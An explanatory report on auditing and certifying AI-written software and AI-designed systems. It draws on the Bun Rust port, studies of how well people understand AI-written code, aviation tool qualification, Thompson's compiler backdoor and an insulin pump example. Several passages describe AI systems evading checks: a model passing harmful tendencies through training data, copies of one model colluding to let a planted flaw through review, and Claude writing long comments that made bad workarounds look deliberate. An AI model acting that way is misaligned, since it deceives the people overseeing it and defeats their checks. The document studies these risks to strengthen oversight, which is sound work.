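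Even the full evidence did not settle the question. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. This uncertainty could remain even if no one was hiding anything, and an audit at AAL-4 might not have removed it.

METR took no payment for the assessment, which avoids the direct conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays the laboratory evaluating its product. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, however, and METR needed the company's permission to do the work, as it would for any future assessment.

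### The White House deadlines

Other developers are now committing to audits too. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

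Hiring an auditor could mean a few weeks of outside testing or years of access to everything. Because of the order of the deadlines, auditors may also start work before there are agreed standards for auditing the controls.

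## When AI systems write the design and the evidence

An evaluator who finds a signature card's unblocking command oddly complicated can ask the engineer who designed it. Graded schemes assume that such a person exists. If an AI system made the design decisions, the company may not employ anyone who can explain why the command works that way.

How serious this is depends on what the AI designed. People can read conventional source code whoever wrote it. They can also read a training method or network architecture devised by AI, although they may not know why it works. A trained model's weights are hard to read even if people wrote all the training code.

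### Eleven days of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside web browsers. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and that the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but his account describes false starts and lists 19 known mistakes that the rewrite introduced.

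Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. For each file, one copy of Claude then wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

Suppose the company now sought a certificate at EAL4 or EAL5, the levels at which evaluators need module descriptions and well-structured code.

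| Evidence | Required from | What the port left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of why attackers cannot bypass or tamper with the security functions | EAL2 | Nothing in Sumner's account |
| Tests of every external interface | EAL3 | About 60,000 tests, which someone would have to match to a list of interfaces |
| Source code | EAL4 | All of it, with a detailed history of changes |
| Description of every module | EAL4 | The old code, file by file, and the translation guide |
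| Justification that the internals are well structured | EAL5 | Claude's notes on where to move code that had circular dependencies |
| Development tools under version control | EAL5 | Prompts and scripts, if the company kept them; the Claude model was a pre-release version |

Sumner's team could answer most of an evaluator's questions, because people designed the Zig version and the Rust code follows it closely, but they would have more trouble where the port departed from the original. For example, Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the Zig code gave each block 2,048 places. In the port, Claude wrote 64 as a temporary value, with a comment about replacing it later, but nobody replaced it. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. An evaluator who asked why the number was 64 would have exposed the mistake, because no one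 had a reason for it.

The company could ask Claude such questions, but a new copy would not remember the work. It would read the code and suggest a plausible reason, much as an outside expert would. Saved transcripts would be better evidence, although a model's written reasoning does not always show what determined its output. If an AI had designed Bun from scratch, the company would have to rely on such answers for the whole program.

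Reading the code would take far longer than writing it did. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines. Assuming an evaluator reads 200 lines an hour, reading them all would take 3,900 hours, or nearly two and a half working years. At five times that speed, it would still take about six months. At the port's peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take six and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

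EAL4 requires evaluators to review only a sample of the code. Reviewing 5% of Bun's code would take about five weeks, but Bun lacks the design description that an evaluator would use to choose the sample.

### How well people understand AI-written code

Programmers usually learn how their code works by writing it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested what happens when AI writes the code. In the experiment, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted small mistakes in both programs for participants to find, such as a minus in place of a plus. On average, participants searched the code they had written alone 20% faster and found 11% more of the mistakes. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood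 significantly less.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied 54 students who built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a working product was poor evidence that its developer understood it.

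Both experiments used small tasks and models well behind today's best. Balepur and colleagues also hid most of the code while asking the questions, whereas a developer can look things up before answering an evaluator. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on questions about how a given change to the code would affect the website, and those questions are closer to what an evaluator wants to know. Oertel and colleagues cite another experiment, with 21 participants, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

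AI-written code is not unusually difficult to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) analysed 5,027 Python files from three AI agents and classified over 90% of the language constructs as basic, much like those in human work. But simple statements can still add up to a design that nobody in the company has thought through. The developer may now have to make sense of code it did not write, as independent evaluators always have.

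### Documents that describe the code too well

The company could also have an AI write the missing design description. There is little direct evidence about how accurate such documents are. Evaluators can check them against the code, as they would a consultant's work, and an AI can quickly correct any discrepancies.

However, an accurate description may not be enough. Suppose the signature card's code compares the PIN before it deducts a try, so a thief can cut the power between the two steps and guess again. An AI that writes the module description from this code will probably describe the same order. The evaluator would then find no mismatch between the description and the code. A design written before the code could have exposed the error because it would record what the designer intended.

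A fluent explanation can also make a bad decision look deliberate. During the port, Claude began adding long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

For AI-written products, evaluators could therefore ask for dated requirements and design decisions that people approved before the AI wrote the code. They could also plant mistakes in a copy of the product, as Oertel and colleagues did, and see whether the developer's staff find them. The Common Criteria do not require such a test.

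### Qualifying the tools that build a product

Engineers already rely on programs that write other programs. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and some aircraft software comes from generators that turn diagrams into code. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet one of the standard's objectives without verifying the tool's output, as Rapita Systems explains. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify tools.

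O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* quotes a definition of "software tool" that includes any program that helps to develop, transform, test or analyse another, which is broad enough to cover an AI coding system. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Under EASA's guidance, a tool's level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the aircraft software.

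| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the developer relies on it to reduce other checks too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only miss an error in what it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An airliner manufacturer could therefore let an AI write the thrust reverser software without qualifying the AI, as long as engineers carry out every review and test that DO-178C requires. The AI then has much the same role as a human programmer, who doesn't go through qualification either. If the manufacturer wants to skip the code review because the AI rarely makes mistakes, it needs to qualify the AI at TQL-1.

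According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, the drafters wanted to encourage automation where a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. To meet that standard for an AI system, the manufacturer and the AI's developer would need to:

- restrict it to a defined task, such as turning low-level requirements in a fixed notation into C code;
- describe all of its functions, how it can fail and how it should respond, for example by refusing an ambiguous requirement;
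- test it against that description, including with faulty inputs, and again in the setting where engineers will use it;
- verify its internal design and measure how much of its code the tests exercise;
- freeze the version and settings, and assess the effects of any change.

The first and last requirements are practical, but describing every function of a general-purpose model is not. Coverage measures also do not assess its weights, the same problem as with the runway detector. A manufacturer that rents access to a commercial model may not learn when the supplier changes it. DO-330 lets buyers of commercial tools supply missing records themselves, but a manufacturer could hardly reconstruct how another company trained its model.

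TQL-5 is more realistic because users need to specify only the functions they rely on. An AI that checks whether code follows a style rule might qualify, although a conventional program can often do this more predictably. It may be better to have an AI write both the code and a proof, and to qualify only the small program that checks the proof.

The Common Criteria have no equivalent levels for tools. From EAL4 upward, each tool that developers use to implement the product must be "well-defined", and its documentation must give every statement and option an unambiguous meaning. Standard programming languages normally qualify, while home-made tools need closer examination. English prompts would clearly fail this test. A developer could argue that the AI is an author and only the compiler is a tool, and the 2012 text does not settle whether this is right.

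One of Bun's regressions shows why build options matter. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!` removes that code from the released version. Claude replaced `assert` with `debug_assert!`, so a necessary step was missing from the released program but still ran in the developers' test version.

The prompts could fall under another requirement, that developers supply every form of the implementation representation they use. Sumner's policy was to correct the process that generated the code rather than edit the code by hand. If engineers mostly edit prompts, an evaluator can reasonably ask to see them as well as the Rust code.

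### Thompson's compiler

At EAL6 and above, the evaluator must also determine that the developer's production procedures, applied to the stored source code, yield the product submitted for testing. This catches a developer who shows evaluators clean code and ships something else, but not a corrupted compiler, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations. The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one inherits both alterations and adds the password to the login program. An evaluator who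 rebuilds the product with the same compiler gets the same backdoor.

One defence, developed by David A. Wheeler, is to build the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the resulting compiler to build that source code again, and compare this second result bit by bit with the suspect compiler. The comparison works if the compilers always produce the same output from the same input.

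Conventional code written by AI is less dangerous in one respect, because any backdoor is in the source code, where evaluators can look for it. Thompson's argument applies more closely to models that help train other models. A model that writes training examples or grades answers could pass on a harmful tendency that isn't in any source file. Wheeler's comparison would not help, because two unrelated models would write different examples, which would produce different weights even if both models were harmless.

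### AI evaluators and shared mistakes

AI can write code much faster than people can read it, so laboratories will be tempted to have AI read it too. Software companies have already begun to do this. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes organisations using AI reviewers to cope with their workload, and collects 54,713 of these reviewers' comments from 341 projects. That count shows how common the practice is, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

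Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code that compiled and looked plausible would free a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then free it again. The 19 known regressions nevertheless got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so an author and a reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

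Shared misunderstandings limit what extra reviewers can achieve. Suppose an AI author makes 100 mistakes and each AI reviewer misses 10% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, two reviewers leave about one mistake. But if five of the 100 come from a misunderstanding shared by the author and all the reviewers, and each reviewer misses 10% of the other 95, two reviewers leave about six mistakes and a hundred reviewers still leave five. Separate copies of one model are especially likely to share misunderstandings. Models from different companies may share fewer, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs suggests that programs written separately by different people still fail on the same difficult inputs.

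At EAL6 and above, the Common Criteria require that the person who accepts a change is not the person who developed it. Two copies of Claude might satisfy a literal reading of this rule, but they provide much less of the independence the rule is meant to secure. If one copy planted a flaw on purpose, the other might have the same reason to let it through.

Checks that do not depend on an AI's judgement are valuable. Bun's tests existed before its port to Rust, and Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors no matter how convincing the code looks. After the port, the team ran software that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers. By July, it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. A laboratory could also plant known flaws to estimate how many an AI evaluator misses, although the estimate holds only for similar flaws.

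### When AI devises the training method

A training method may be only a few hundred lines of code, so it is easy to read. Understanding why it works is harder, but that is also true of many methods people invented, which engineers adopted because they did well in experiments. EASA wants training choices to be traceable, and an AI that tries thousands of variants can keep a full record of each, which could meet that aim better than an engineer's notes do.

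Evaluators should focus mainly on what the method rewards. Suppose an AI adds a term to the training objective for a medical model, and the model's test scores improve. The model may have learned something about patients or a quirk of the simulator that produced the test data. To find out which, someone has to understand the term well enough to design a test that would give different results in the two cases.

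A new architecture could also make existing interpretability tools less useful, since researchers design many of these tools for particular kinds of networks. If an AI searches only for better performance, nothing steers it away from such architectures. Developers could make the search favor readable designs too, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

### A hypothetical insulin pump, level by level

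In a hypothetical case, a company wants to sell an insulin pump in which a small neural network sets the dose every five minutes, based on the patient's glucose level and meal records. An AI system chose the architecture and training method and wrote all the code and documents. The security target states that nobody can cause an overdose by sending false meal records. In particular, the pump must deliver no insulin when measured glucose is below 4 mmol/L, and never more than five units in an hour.

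The company could rely on the network itself to keep doses within these limits, or it could add a limiter, a conventional 500-line program that blocks any dose outside them. The table shows whether the evidence for each option could be produced today.

| Level | Main evidence added | Network | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interface description, evaluator's tests | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Basic design, security architecture, developer's tests | Partly: the network is a single block | Yes |
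| EAL3 | Explanation of how each enforcing subsystem works | Partly: test results, but little explanation | Yes |
| EAL4 | Module descriptions, implementation representation, well-defined tools | Weights and code, but no adequate module descriptions | Yes, if the certifier accepts the AI as an author |
| EAL5 | Well-structured internals, tests of modules | Only in research on small networks | Yes |
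| EAL6 | Formal model with proof, complete mapping from design to implementation | Proofs of simple dose limits, but no complete mapping | Yes |
| EAL7 | Proof that the subsystems match the specification | No | Yes, with specialist work |

The network fails at EAL4 because it lacks module descriptions, and a human-designed network would fail for the same reason. AI authorship adds problems at lower levels. At EAL2, for example, someone must be able to explain why the security architecture prevents false meal records from bypassing the limits. The company's staff may know only what the AI's documents state, and even an audit at AAL-4 would not necessarily close that gap.

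Proofs about the network could be useful even though the design is missing. For a network with a few inputs and a few hundred neurons, a verification tool might prove that the dose is zero for every glucose value below 4 mmol/L.

The limiter is far easier to certify. At 200 lines an hour, an evaluator can read all of it in two and a half hours, so it hardly matters that an AI wrote it. The company would probably assign the overdose claim to the limiter and leave the network outside the evaluation. It could then advertise a pump with an EAL6 certificate, even though the certificate covered only the two limits. If the network ordered four units an hour all night for a patient who needed one, the limiter would allow every dose until the patient's glucose fell below 4 mmol/L. By then, the insulin already delivered could push it dangerously low.
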